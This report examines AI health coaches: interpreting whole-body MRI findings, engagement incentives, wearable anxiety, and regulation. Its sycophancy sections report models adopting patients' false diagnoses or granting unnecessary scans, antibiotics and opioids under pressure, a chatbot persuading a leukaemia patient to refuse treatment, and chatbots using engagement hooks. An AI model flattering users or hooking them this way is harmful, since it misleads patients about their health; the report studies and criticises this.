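A scan report is harder to explain than a blood panel. Each blood result comes with a reference range, but a scan report describes lumps, cysts and shadows in language meant for doctors, and a healthy person's report may list several. Whole-body magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is also becoming easier to buy. In November 2026, Fitnescity Health began selling it across the United States for $995 to $2,995. Partner health apps can themselves handle the booking and show the results, according to Imaging Technology News' *Fitnescity Health Offering Whole-Body MRI Nationwide* (2026).

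### How often a scan finds something

According to *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (Kierans, Hentel and colleagues, 2026), 78% to 97% of people without symptoms have a reportable finding. Many of these findings are signs of ordinary ageing. More than half of people in their forties have wear in the spine, and about half have small bright spots on a brain scan. Neither needs another scan if the person has no symptoms.

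Estimates of how many people have a finding that matters vary enormously. Datta, Chodakiewitz and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evidence from 80,000+ Whole-Body MRIs*, graded the scans of 81,786 customers of Prenuvo, the company they work for. About 61% had something worth at least a conversation with a doctor, but only about 5% needed a diagnostic work-up. At Weill Cornell, a New York medical college that also sells the scan, about 30% of the first 160 patients needed follow-up, according to RSNA's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks*. (RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America.)

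*Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* (Gibson, Paul and colleagues, 2018) pooled 32 studies of 27,643 people without symptoms. It estimated that 3.9% of people whose brain and body are both scanned have a potentially serious finding, or 12.8% if findings of uncertain importance are included. Results varied so much between studies that the 3.9% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 27.1%.

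Part of the disagreement comes from how closely people examine the scans. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* compared two ways of checking scans from the project's first 1,000 volunteers. Radiologists who reviewed every image flagged potentially serious findings in 179 people. Radiographers, who run the scanners, flagged only what they happened to notice, which led to such findings in 18 people.

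Few studies followed people long enough to learn whether their incidental findings were serious. Gibson and colleagues found reliable follow-up for only 234 people, most of whom had had only a brain scan. The finding proved serious in 48, harmless in 69 and unclear in the other 117. No study counted the tests these people went through.

The chance that an incidental finding is cancer depends heavily on the organ. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues, 2018) combined 20 earlier reviews covering 627,073 patients, some of whom had symptoms unrelated to the finding.

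| Organ | Incidental findings that were cancer | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 42% | 31–54% |
| Ovary | 28% | 11–48% |
| Thyroid | 28% | 20–37% |
| Colon* | 17% | 12–21% |
| Prostate* | 11% | 1–28% |
| Parotid (a salivary gland)* | 5% | 2–10% |
| Adrenal gland | Under 1% | 0–0.5% |
| Brain | Under 1% | Close to 0 |

*These figures include people who already had cancer.

Only the adrenal figure met the researchers' standards for both the amount and the consistency of evidence. The likelihood of cancer also varies with the type of scan. *Incidentally detected breast lesions* cites a study in which 55% of breast findings on positron emission tomography (PET) were cancer, compared with 35% on computed tomography (CT) and 8% on MRI. A coach that quoted 42% to a woman with a breast finding on MRI could overstate her risk fivefold.

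An incidental finding can also be a cancer that isn't dangerous, as thyroid cancer in South Korea showed. O'Sullivan and colleagues had no data on whether finding these cancers helped anyone.

### The dispute over scanning healthy people

Prenuvo's doctors argue that whole-body MRI fills a gap because most cancers have no screening test. In the company's own study, 68% of the cancers found were in organs that have no screening test. Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides (2025), in *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI*, add that whole-body MRI finds cancer in about 1.6% to 2.2% of people. By their figures, mammography finds it in 0.4% to 0.5% of screens, and lung CT scans of heavy smokers find it in about 1%.

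Patel, Brook and Durand (2026), in *Evaluating Whole-Body MRI Screening on Its Own Merits*, also object to judging the scan on cancer alone. They point out that it can reveal fatty liver, aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and fibroids, and that customers often want this information. They accept that no trial has shown that the scans save lives, but reply that critics have little direct evidence of harm either. All three are Prenuvo employees with a financial stake in the company.

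About 14 months after their scans, 92.7% of customers surveyed called the scan highly valuable and said they would have it again, according to Imaging Technology News' *Research* (2026). Only 17 of the roughly 220 respondents (a total inferred from the percentages) reported anxiety over a false alarm, and 13 of those 17 still thought the scan was worth it.

The American College of Radiology (2023) does not think there is enough evidence to recommend total-body screening for people without symptoms, risk factors or a relevant family history. It expects the scans to produce many vague findings that lead to expense and needless procedures without improving health. The Dutch radiologist Thomas Kwee told the Radiological Society of North America that clinics in the Netherlands are not allowed to offer whole-body MRI to screen healthy people.

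Davenport gives small kidney and thyroid masses as examples of findings that doctors keep removing even though aggressive treatment doesn't help most patients. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he and the radiologist Scott Reeder wrote that screening works only if it finds important disease at a time when treatment leads to a better outcome than never finding it. Davenport told MedCity News (2026) that the makers of weight-loss drugs had to prove that their products worked before selling them, while companies selling diagnostic tests didn't have to.

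The comparison with mammography doesn't show whether the scan helps, because a scan that found many harmless tumours would also have a high detection rate. The comparison is also uneven, because a first scan picks up tumours that have built up over years, whereas many mammograms are repeats.

The satisfaction survey has a similar problem, because people with an overdiagnosed cancer may be the most grateful for their scan. It also had no comparison group. *Provider and patient perceptions on the usage of whole-body magnetic resonance imaging* lists two Italian satisfaction studies that also lacked one. In another Italian study, only 61 of 121 people with abnormal findings completed the planned four-year follow-up.

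Patel and colleagues are right that direct evidence of harm is thin. The best comparison may be a German study that Kierans and colleagues describe, in which 2,969 of 5,019 people had a whole-body MRI. Over two years, outpatient care cost an average of €2,839 per person in the scanned group and €2,547 in the other group. Costs were higher even for people whose scans had no reported findings. This suggests that scanning leads to more care, but people who agree to a scan may also tend to see doctors more often. The study did not show whether the additional care made anyone healthier.

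The case for scanning is much stronger for people with a high inherited risk. *Evaluation of whole-body MRI for cancer early detection in Li-Fraumeni syndrome* followed 75 people with a genetic condition that causes many cancers. Their first scans found three cancers, a rate of 4%, although their median age was only 37. Among Prenuvo customers aged 35 to 49, the rate was 1.4%.

If a user asks whether to buy a scan, the coach should first ask about family history and symptoms. It can then tell a healthy person at ordinary risk: "The scan will almost certainly find something. Nobody knows whether it helps people like you live longer. It doesn't replace a mammogram or bowel screening, and the findings could affect your life insurance."

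### What happens to 1,000 people

The best available starting point is *Noncontrast screening whole body MRI with diffusion-weighted imaging for multi cancer detection* (Westgate, Nayeri and colleagues, 2025), which followed 1,011 people who had a Prenuvo scan in 2022. The table rescales its results to 1,000 people and fills the gaps from other sources.

| Out of 1,000 people scanned | Number | Basis |
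|---|---|---|
| Have at least one new finding | 930 | Same study, as reported by Kierans and colleagues |
| Have a finding that needs follow-up | 300 | Weill Cornell's first patients (RSNA) |
| Have a biopsy to make a diagnosis | 41 | Westgate and colleagues |
| Have such a biopsy and no cancer | 20 | Westgate and colleagues |
| Learn that they have cancer | 22 | Westgate and colleagues |
| Have a cancer that the scan missed | 2 | Westgate and colleagues |
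| Are overdiagnosed | 7 | Assumption: one in three of the cancers found |
| Live longer because of the scan | Unknown | No trial |

If all 300 people have at least one further test, about 278 will go through follow-up without having cancer, or nearly 13 for each person who has it. Some of the 278 will learn something useful, such as that they have an aneurysm. The 300 is the least certain of the sourced numbers because it comes from only about 160 patients. It would be about 50 based on Prenuvo's own grading and about 180 based on the UK Biobank radiologists' review.

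The number of cancers may be too high for a typical group. A pooled analysis cited by Kierans and colleagues found cancer in 1.57% of people, or about 16 in 1,000. About 18% of the Prenuvo customers had booked the scan because of a specific symptom, but they don't explain the difference, because the cancer rate was about the same without them. The scans probably missed more cancers than the two counted, both of which were in the breast. The researchers learned about later diagnoses by phoning people after a median of 14 months, and a slow cancer could take much longer to appear.

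No study has measured overdiagnosis from whole-body MRI. If one in ten of the cancers were harmless, about 2 people would be overdiagnosed, and if half were, 11 would be. About 64% of the cancers seemed not to have spread, which could be because they were caught in time or because they would never have spread.

Even the 15 people with dangerous cancers don't all benefit from the scan. Some would have noticed symptoms in time to be cured without it, and others already have disease that treatment can't stop. The scan extends life only for the rest, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

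### How radiologists choose the next step

Radiologists base their advice on a finding's size and appearance and on the person's risk of disease. The rule for lumps in the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys and make hormones, is fairly simple. O'Sullivan and colleagues quote a 2016 European guideline under which a lump needs no further imaging if a CT scan without contrast dye shows three things:

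- It is smaller than 4 centimetres.
- It looks the same throughout.
- Its density is 10 Hounsfield units or less. (On this CT scale, water is 0 and fat is below 0.)

A low density suggests that the lump is rich in fat and therefore benign. If the lump fails any of these tests, the doctor has to investigate further.

A 2009 American guideline advised repeat scans after three to six months and then every year for one or two years. O'Sullivan and colleagues consider this excessive because so few of the lumps are cancer. A coach that had learned the older guideline could recommend several unnecessary scans to a healthy person.

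Lung nodules, small spots in the lung, require more judgement. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (Nasta, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) summarises the widely used Fleischner criteria, which are based on a nodule's size and shape and the person's age and smoking history. A tiny, smooth nodule in a young non-smoker may need nothing more. Doctors often repeat the scan later for a larger nodule to see whether it has grown, and a large or irregular one may need a biopsy.

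The Fleischner criteria apply to nodules found on CT, and MRI shows the lungs poorly. *Significant Pulmonary and Mediastinal Findings in Patient Driven MRI Whole Body Screening* (Fong, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118,019 Prenuvo scans and found that the median lung nodule measured 7 millimetres. Radiologists rated 6.8% of the nodules as suspicious, with a median size of 17 millimetres. The researchers did not report how many were cancer. If an MRI report mentions a 7-millimetre nodule, a coach should not use the Fleischner criteria to give the user a follow-up date. The user should ask the radiologist whether a CT scan is needed.

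Thyroid nodules have a similar problem, because the usual rules depend on how a nodule looks on ultrasound. Weill Cornell therefore sends people with a thyroid nodule on MRI for an ultrasound, then uses the nodule's size and appearance on that scan to decide whether to stop, watch or take a biopsy. The ultrasound is reasonable, but it can start a cascade like Ruth's, so the coach should explain overdiagnosis beforehand.

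### What a coach should take from the report

Before explaining a finding, the coach should extract these details and show them to the user to check:

- the type and date of the scan, and whether it used contrast dye
- the organ, the size of the finding with its units, and the radiologist's exact description
- any comparison with earlier scans
- the recommended next step and its timing
- anything the scan could not show well

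Weill Cornell's standard report notes that MRI does not show lung tissue well, so a coach that told a smoker "your lungs are clear" would overstate the result.

The coach should not diagnose from the images or make the radiologist's wording more certain. "Probably benign" does not mean "benign", and "cannot exclude cancer" does not mean that cancer is likely. The coach also should not cancel a recommended test or add one of its own. If the report gives no recommendation, the coach can help the user ask the radiologist, "Does this need follow-up, and if so, when?"

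A coach reading the first scan reports of two Weill Cornell patients could not have known which one had cancer. One had a 2.1-centimetre kidney lesion that could have been either a cyst containing blood or a solid tumour. The radiologist recommended an MRI with contrast dye, but the patient put it off. A year later the lesion had grown to 3.6 centimetres, and surgery confirmed cancer. The other patient, aged 38, had a 1.4-centimetre lump in the stomach. After a CT scan, an endoscopy and a biopsy, it turned out to be harmless pancreatic tissue in the wrong place.

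The coach can still help prevent some needless follow-up. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 abdominal scan reports in which checking the patient's earlier scans would have made 4.1% of the follow-up recommendations unnecessary. The coach can ask whether the user has had a scan before, even of another part of the body, and suggest sending those images to the radiologist.

Kierans and colleagues describe a woman who received her report through an online portal at 8:30 p.m., a day or two before her appointment to discuss it. The report mentioned a "splenic artery aneurysm". After searching the internet, she believed she had a 10% chance of imminent rupture and death, and with nobody to call, she drove to the emergency room. People may well turn to a coach at that hour. The coach should first tell them whether the radiologist marked the finding as urgent, and if the report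 doesn't make this clear, give them the number of an on-call clinician.

Weill Cornell uses language models to write its patient reports, drawing on a library of plain explanations that staff built for common findings. A model matches each finding to an explanation and adds a picture, and then a nurse practitioner and a radiologist check the draft. Kierans and colleagues don't report whether patients understand these reports better. A consumer coach could use a similar library, but no clinician would check its drafts.

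### One adrenal lump, explained three ways

Suppose a healthy 52-year-old woman uploads a CT report describing a lump in her left adrenal gland. The lump measures 1.8 centimetres, looks uniform and has a density of 4 Hounsfield units. The radiologist calls it a probable adenoma (a benign growth) and recommends no further imaging.

That does not mean she needs no follow-up at all. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that about 12% of people with these lumps produce slightly too much cortisol, a stress hormone, and the American guideline advises checking everyone for hormone problems. The coach first asks whether she has ever had cancer, and whether she has high blood pressure or spells of headache, sweating and a pounding heart. She answers no to all of these, so it writes:

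> Your scan shows a 1.8 cm lump in your left adrenal gland, a small gland above the kidney that makes hormones. The radiologist thinks it's benign and doesn't recommend another scan. In people who have never had cancer, fewer than 1 in 100 of these lumps are cancer, and yours has the size and appearance that doctors expect of a harmless one. A scan can't show whether the lump makes too much of a hormone, and about 12 in 100 people with one make slightly too much cortisol. I suggest booking a routine appointment in the next month or so to ask whether you need a hormone test. If you start having spells of headache, sweating and a pounding heart, it's important to call your doctor within a day.

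If she already has those spells, the same lump needs attention sooner. A few adrenal tumours release adrenaline-like hormones that can raise blood pressure dangerously, and a benign appearance on a scan doesn't show whether this one does. The coach should lead with her symptoms:

> Please call your doctor today about your spells of headache, sweating and a pounding heart, and mention the lump in your adrenal gland. Lumps like this occasionally release hormones that cause these symptoms, and a blood or urine test can check for those hormones. The scan is reassuring about cancer, but it doesn't explain how you feel. Call an ambulance if you have chest pain, struggle to breathe or get a sudden, severe headache.

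Now suppose she has no symptoms but had breast cancer six years ago. O'Sullivan and colleagues left people with a history of cancer out of their main adrenal analysis, because a new lump in such a person could be cancer that has spread. The "fewer than 1 in 100" figure therefore doesn't apply to her:

> Your scan shows a 1.8 cm lump in your left adrenal gland. The radiologist thinks it's benign, and its low density is a good sign. But breast cancer can spread to this gland, and the report doesn't mention that you've had it, so the radiologist may not have known. I recommend contacting your cancer team this week and asking them to review the scan, compare it with your older ones and tell you whether you need another test. They can also arrange the hormone test that people with these lumps usually need.

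## Keeping engagement, sales and legal caution out of the advice

In the adrenal examples, the coach had no reason to prefer one answer, but a real company often does. It may earn more if the user opens the app every day or buys another blood panel, and its lawyers may want no message to count as medical advice. There is good evidence that chatbots give in to insistent users, and weaker evidence that wearables make some people anxious. The suspicion that companies design health coaches to keep people checking rests mostly on what they stand to gain.

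### What companies reward

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that healthcare's main problem with AI is an old one: the person making a decision does not always share the goals of the person it affects. His *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week and has no warning signs. Nearly every guideline advises against an MRI scan at this point, but an AI tuned to protect a hospital from lawsuits or to increase its income might recommend one anyway.

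Wachter makes a similar complaint about the chatbots that patients use. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports his view that companies build them "to be sticky", meaning that they hold people's attention without necessarily serving their health. The paper gives no data to support this, so it is best treated as an argument from incentives.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people got what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful, and it hopes that satisfied users will subscribe for the long term.

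Return visits can be a misleading measure of how well a health coach helps people. One person may come back every day because the coach is helping them stop smoking, and another because yesterday's heart-rate reading frightened them, but both are counted the same way. Oura's figure for how often beta testers returned to its chatbot has the same problem. A healthy person who learns that a result needs no action should have less reason to come back, so a company that rewards return visits would count some of its best answers as failures.

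Several common features encourage people to keep checking. A daily score gives them a reason to look every morning, a streak makes a missed day feel like a loss, an alert brings them back to the app, and a closing question prolongs the conversation. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, people who recorded their own heart rhythm felt safer when the automatic reading was normal, and some became anxious when it was abnormal. Either feeling could lead them to record again. Repeated recording would resemble the reassurance-seeking that Guo and colleagues worry about in people with health anxiety, although the study's interviews did not measure how often anyone checked.

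Some evidence links a chatbot's words to longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who used chatbots heavily, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may have prompted the chatbot to send such messages. The participants were also very different from people who ask a health coach about cholesterol.

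*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a checklist for spotting "engagement hooks" in a chatbot's replies. The checklist covers withholding information to create a cliffhanger, making the user feel guilty for being away, promising to be always available, and inviting the user back for no particular purpose. A coach that ends a reply with "There's one more thing in your results that might surprise you" would clearly fail the first item.

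Some closing questions improve the advice, while others only keep the user talking. Wachter told PBS, for *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*, that chatbots will get really good when they go back and forth with patients more as doctors do. Under the earlier rule, a coach should ask only if the answer could change the advice. For someone with a raised liver enzyme, that rule allows "Do you take any medicines?" but not "Would you like to see how your liver compares with other people's?"

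### Wearables, worry and medical care

Most of the studies that link wearables to worry follow people who already have atrial fibrillation. These patients have more reason to watch their hearts than most users of a health coach.

Lindsey Rosman's team compared 83 patients who used a wearable with 89 who did not, in *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024). Over nine months, the users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more worried about their treatment. They also had more heart tests and ablations, procedures that scar small areas of heart tissue to block faulty electrical signals. According to UNC School of Medicine's *Wearable Devices Can Increase Health Anxiety*, about one in five users felt intense fear and anxiety after an irregular-rhythm notification, and a similar share routinely contacted their doctors about abnormal recordings.

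*Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* (Wang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern among 125 patients who used wearables and 500 matched patients who did not. Within 90 days, 17.6% of the users had an ablation, compared with 7.4% of the others. Average pulse rates were nearly identical in the two groups.

Neither study shows that the devices caused the extra care. Anxious people may be more likely to buy a watch, and *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life* found that preoccupation with symptoms is independently associated with greater use of care. Wang and colleagues also identified users from doctors' notes that mentioned a wearable, so they probably picked up patients whose readings were a reason for the visit. The similar pulse rates don't show that the additional ablations were useless,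 because ablation is mainly meant to restore a normal rhythm, and the researchers did not measure how often it did.

Alerts can also worry people who have no known heart disease. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* describes a Michigan study in which researchers gave Apple Watches to 6,765 adults and asked them to report any irregular-rhythm notification between March and July 2019. The researchers followed up 86 people who had one and assessed 76, of whom 32 (42%) reported anxiety about it. Among the 59 who sent in an ECG from the watch, 52 had a normal rhythm at the time. Doctors diagnosed at least five cases of atrial fibrillation, so roughly six people reported anxiety for every diagnosed case. Some of the normal recordings may have missed a rhythm that comes and goes, and Apple may have improved its software in the seven years since.

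The best evidence that a number can cause harm comes from a 2023 experiment described in Timmerman Report's *Wellness Tech* (2026). People who walked about 7,000 steps a day wore Apple Watches, some of which displayed a false count. After four weeks, those who saw a count 40% too low ate worse, felt worse, and had higher blood pressure and heart rates than those who saw the true count. A count 40% too high made no difference. A coach that gives a healthy man an F for his heart could plausibly do similar harm, though the experiment tested only step counts.

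Other results are more reassuring. *Smartwatch Use and Physician Well-Being*, a randomised trial, found that physicians who wore a smartwatch for six months had 54% lower odds of burnout than the comparison group, and about the same levels of stress and depressive symptoms. But physicians are better than most people at judging what an odd reading means. *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* found that anxiety changed similarly in patients who had owned a smart device before and those who hadn't. That comparison can't show whether wearing a watch made both groups more anxious.

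Wearables therefore seem to upset a minority of people, perhaps a fifth of those with a heart-rhythm problem, and leave many others unharmed. Some users do become obsessed, but their stories don't show how common this is. Timmerman Report mentions people who sleep badly because they worry about their sleep scores, and a ring owner who constantly tried to hit targets that would "make the ring happy".

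### The case for engagement

Companies can fairly reply that a coach has to hold people's interest, because an app can't help people change their habits once they stop opening it. Timmerman Report cites two large reviews in which wearables increased physical activity slightly but had mixed effects on health. It also describes an analysis of a programme that combined wearables with incentives for members of the insurer Aetna. In the first year, members who enrolled spent about $10 a month less on medical care than similar people who did not. Nearly all of the savings came from fewer specialist, mental-health and non-urgent emergency visits. People chose whether to enrol, so the programme may have attracted those who were already doing well, but the result at least shows that tracking does not always lead to more care.

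Tracking also helps some patients learn what affects them. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, one person described using an Apple Watch to confirm what they suspected from their symptoms, then cutting back on alcohol, caffeine and stress when episodes became more frequent. Participants without symptoms valued alerts to episodes they would otherwise have missed.

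The habit to build is the walk or the earlier bedtime, and opening the app is only a means to it. Someone giving up smoking may need a daily message for several weeks, while someone with a normal blood panel needs none about it until the next test. A coach could keep frequent contact for habits the user has chosen to change, reduce it as the habit settles, and leave measurements with no agreed action out of the daily routine. This would keep most of the benefit that companies claim for engagement, though users would return to the app less often.

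### Giving in to the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It makes a coach pleasant to talk to, but it can lead the coach to treat a user's worry about an illness as a diagnosis.

*The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether nine models, including the current free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, would change their diagnoses when a patient insisted on a different one. In each test, a model read one of 1,391 cases and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted over three turns that they had a particular condition. The patient never added a new symptom or test result, so the model had no medical reason to change its ranking.

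On average, the models adopted the patient's false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the belief was close to the correct answer, the average rose to 32.1%, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 10.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 15.7%. Some models also accepted a disease that the researchers had made up. Google's open model Gemma 3 did so half the time and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models agreed 43% of the time with patients who described a rare disease and a long history of dismissal by doctors.

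Models also moved to diagnoses that the patient had not suggested. When the patient's belief was close to the correct answer, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, far more often than it adopted the belief. A simulated patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a condition caused more changes than most of those who named one. Some changes may have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, because many of the cases were very hard. Even so, a user who dislikes the answer "you don't need to do anything" may get a different one just by sounding unconvinced.

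Agreeing with users can lead to too little care as well as too much. One of the simulated patients feared a serious diagnosis and pressed for a more acceptable one. Manoranjan and colleagues also recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. A chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. He refused the treatment, even after two doctors whose study the chatbot had cited told his son the chatbot was wrong. He relented too late and died of the cancer.

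Demands for tests and drugs work in much the same way. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 19 models played an emergency doctor in 1,425 simulated visits. Each model received the guideline recommendations and instructions to be helpful and empathetic. A simulated patient then spent ten exchanges demanding an unnecessary test or drug and never accepted a refusal.

| What the patient demanded | How often the models agreed |
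|---|---|
| A CT scan for a typical migraine | 44.0% |
| Antibiotics for a viral sinus infection | 37.9% |
| Opioids for recent back pain | 27.2% |

The models gave in least often to the most obviously dangerous request. They may have treated scans as harmless, as many patients do. Tactics such as pleading fear, quoting a study or continuing to insist all worked about equally often, between 35% and 39% of the time.

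Results varied widely by model. Seven models gave in less than 10% of the time, six gave in during more than half of visits, and two never gave in. Larger and newer models were not consistently firmer. The tested models were available in October 2025, and few real users would argue through ten refusals, so the averages are a poor guide to how often a coach gives in today. But the two models that never gave in were under instructions to be empathetic, so a company can't claim that an empathetic coach has to give in.

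Training on people's ratings may explain some of this, because people like to hear that they are right. Peng and colleagues suggest this, and Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which models trained to be warmer accepted false beliefs more often. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company withdrew the update and changed how it used feedback. This shows that a company can produce sycophancy by accident, but it isn't evidence that any company keeps it on purpose to bring people back.

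A coach can resist by following a simple rule. Before it changes its advice, it should identify the new fact that justifies the change. If the user has added a symptom, a result or a piece of family history, the coach should think again. If the user has only repeated the request, the advice should stay the same. To someone with a typical migraine who asks for a scan a third time, the coach could write:

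> I understand that a scan would feel reassuring. Nothing you've told me since your first message makes a dangerous cause more likely, so my advice hasn't changed. It would change if you had a sudden, very severe headache, a fever with a stiff neck, confusion, or weakness on one side. Any of those would be a reason to call an ambulance. Has anything about the headache changed since yesterday?

The last question matters because people who insist are sometimes right. A coach trained only to hold its position would miss the person who keeps asking because their pain is getting worse.

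### Coaches that sell the next step

Several companies now provide health advice and also sell services that such advice can recommend. Amazon's assistant explains laboratory results, books appointments at the company's One Medical clinics and arranges prescription renewals through Amazon Pharmacy. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) describes it as a pipeline from digital triage to a clinic visit. Verily, a sister company of Google, has a free assistant that can recommend preventive screening, and also runs a virtual care programme for chronic conditions such as diabetes. WHOOP sells a blood panel and the action plan that follows it.

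Microsoft's Copilot Health instead links to directories where users can search for a clinician by location, insurance and language. This seems less likely to favour one seller, although Microsoft may have its own commercial reasons for the choice.

Selling the next step can help the user, since someone with a worrying result can see a clinician within hours. But with these arrangements, the company earns more from some answers than from others. That doesn't prove the coaches give biased advice, though the models already tend to recommend too much.

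Social media provides the clearest evidence of what happens when people stand to gain from a test. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel et al., 2025) analysed 982 posts from accounts with a combined 194 million followers. The posts covered five tests that companies sell to healthy people: full-body MRI, blood tests for many cancers at once, and tests of testosterone, egg count and gut bacteria.

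| What the post did | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Mentioned a benefit | 87.1% |
| Had a promotional tone | 83.8% |
| Encouraged people to get the test | 50.7% |
| Used a personal story | 33.9% |
| Mentioned a harm | 14.7% |
| Cited scientific evidence | 6.4% |
| Mentioned overdiagnosis or overuse | 6.1% |

About 68% of the account holders had a financial interest. Public Health Post's *Misleading Information About Popular Medical Tests on Social Media* reports that people without one were more likely to mention harms and less likely to simply promote the test. Physicians were also more balanced, with about 4.5 times the odds of mentioning a harm.

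Money may not explain the whole difference, because people who already believe in a test are also more likely to go into business with its maker. The study also did not measure whether anyone who saw a post went on to have a test. It is still a useful warning for companies, because very few of the posts needed a false statement to mislead. A coach that described everything a full-body scan can find but left out overdiagnosis could sell scans to people who would not have wanted them if they had known about it, even if every sentence was accurate.

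An insurer that runs a health coach would have the opposite incentive, to discourage care. Wachter imagines a 58-year-old woman with obesity, prediabetes and early sleep apnoea whose doctor thinks a weight-loss drug could change her future. An AI run for whoever pays for the drug may be slow to suggest it. Owens and Bettelheim report that patients and families are suing UnitedHealth over an AI tool that predicts when care after a hospital stay should end. The plaintiffs allege that the tool replaced physicians' judgement, and the company denies using it to decide coverage. Financial incentives can lead a coach to miss disease as well as to overdiagnose it.

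### How the wellness label works

In the United States, a product's legal status depends on what its maker intends it for, so makers have a reason to describe a feature as being for wellness even when it deals with a disease. Regulators and companies have disagreed most openly about this in the case of blood pressure.

In July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent WHOOP a warning letter about Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates blood pressure using the company's band. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature. The FDA said the company needed authorisation to sell it because estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. WHOOP publicly disagreed and continued to offer the feature.

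Under guidance the FDA issued in January 2026, a non-invasive wearable can now estimate blood pressure as a wellness product if its maker intends it only for wellness and does not present it as a replacement for an authorised device. It may also suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the expected range, but the message should not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. The guidance describes how the agency plans to apply the law and does not bind companies as a regulation would.

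Google launched its Health Guardian features for the Pixel Watch in September 2026 (Weaver, *Our new health and safety tools are live*). One of them, Blood Pressure Trends, gives a monthly report. Boxall (2026) writes in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* that this report may warn of high blood pressure, and he quotes small print describing the feature as "intended for general wellness and informational purposes only" and not for diagnosing any condition. Whether a particular report fits the FDA's guidance would depend on its exact wording.

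A disclaimer of this kind does not change what people understand from the message above it. This hypothetical alert has one:

> Your blood pressure trend was HIGH on 22 of the last 30 nights. This pattern is common in people with hypertension, which can damage the heart, brain and kidneys. *For general wellness and informational purposes only. Not intended to diagnose any condition.*

Most people would conclude that they have hypertension, because they read about a finding, a disease and its consequences in the first two sentences, and only then reach the small print saying that none of this is a diagnosis. A more cautious lawyer might replace the message with "Some of your readings were outside your usual range. You may wish to speak to a professional." That is safer for the company, but the user doesn't learn what the watch detected or how soon to act, so someone with very high blood pressure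 could easily ignore it.

A more useful alert would be specific:

> Your watch can't measure blood pressure, but this month it picked up a pattern that sometimes goes with high blood pressure. To find out whether yours is high, measure it with an arm cuff twice a day for a week. If the average is 130/80 or higher, book a routine appointment and take the readings with you. If any reading is 180/120 or higher, rest five minutes and measure again. If it's still that high, get medical advice the same day, and call an ambulance if you also have chest pain, trouble breathing, weakness or blurred vision.

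This version names a condition and gives clinical thresholds, so a company would probably need the FDA's clearance to send it. The wellness label encourages vague messages because precise ones can turn the product into a medical device. Apple obtained clearance for its hypertension notification, and the notification's published sensitivity and specificity let a coach explain how often an alert is right. A company that believes its sensor can detect signs of disease should seek clearance and clearly say that the sensor can do this. Without the evidence for clearance, it has little reason to send the alert.

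European Union law also classifies software by the maker's intended purpose and excludes lifestyle and wellbeing software from its medical device rules. Software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent body before sale. Great Britain uses a similar test, and a maker's advertising counts as evidence of intended purpose. Boxall cites a UK Parliament briefing that warns that consumer devices outside medical regulation may get less scrutiny for safety, security and unequal performance between groups.

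A New York Times article that Khaleej Times ran under the title *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* reports that most general chatbot models no longer show a disclaimer when people ask about their health, though they routinely suggest diagnoses and advise on treatment. OpenAI and Microsoft both told the newspaper that their chatbots' advice should not replace a doctor's. Bringing back the disclaimers would do little by itself. A company should also test its messages on readers with the small print removed, and rewrite any message that leads them to name a disease the data can't establish.

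Legal uncertainty may add to the caution. Legal experts told Owens and Bettelheim that existing malpractice and product liability law fits AI badly, partly because a model's performance varies from place to place. A company that can't predict what a court would hold it responsible for may well prefer to send everyone to a doctor.

### Separating advice from the business

Companies could adopt several safeguards without waiting for new laws. The research described above supports some of these safeguards much more strongly than others, and much of the support is indirect.

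| Safeguard | Has anyone tried or tested it? |
|---|---|
| Judge success by something other than time spent | OpenAI says it does this, but its post gives no results |
| Let conversations end | OpenAI has added break reminders to long chats and gives no figures on their effect; *EUDAIMONIA* offers a way to score hooks |
| Change advice only when the user adds a fact | Not tested as a rule, but two of Peng and colleagues' 19 models refused every unnecessary request |
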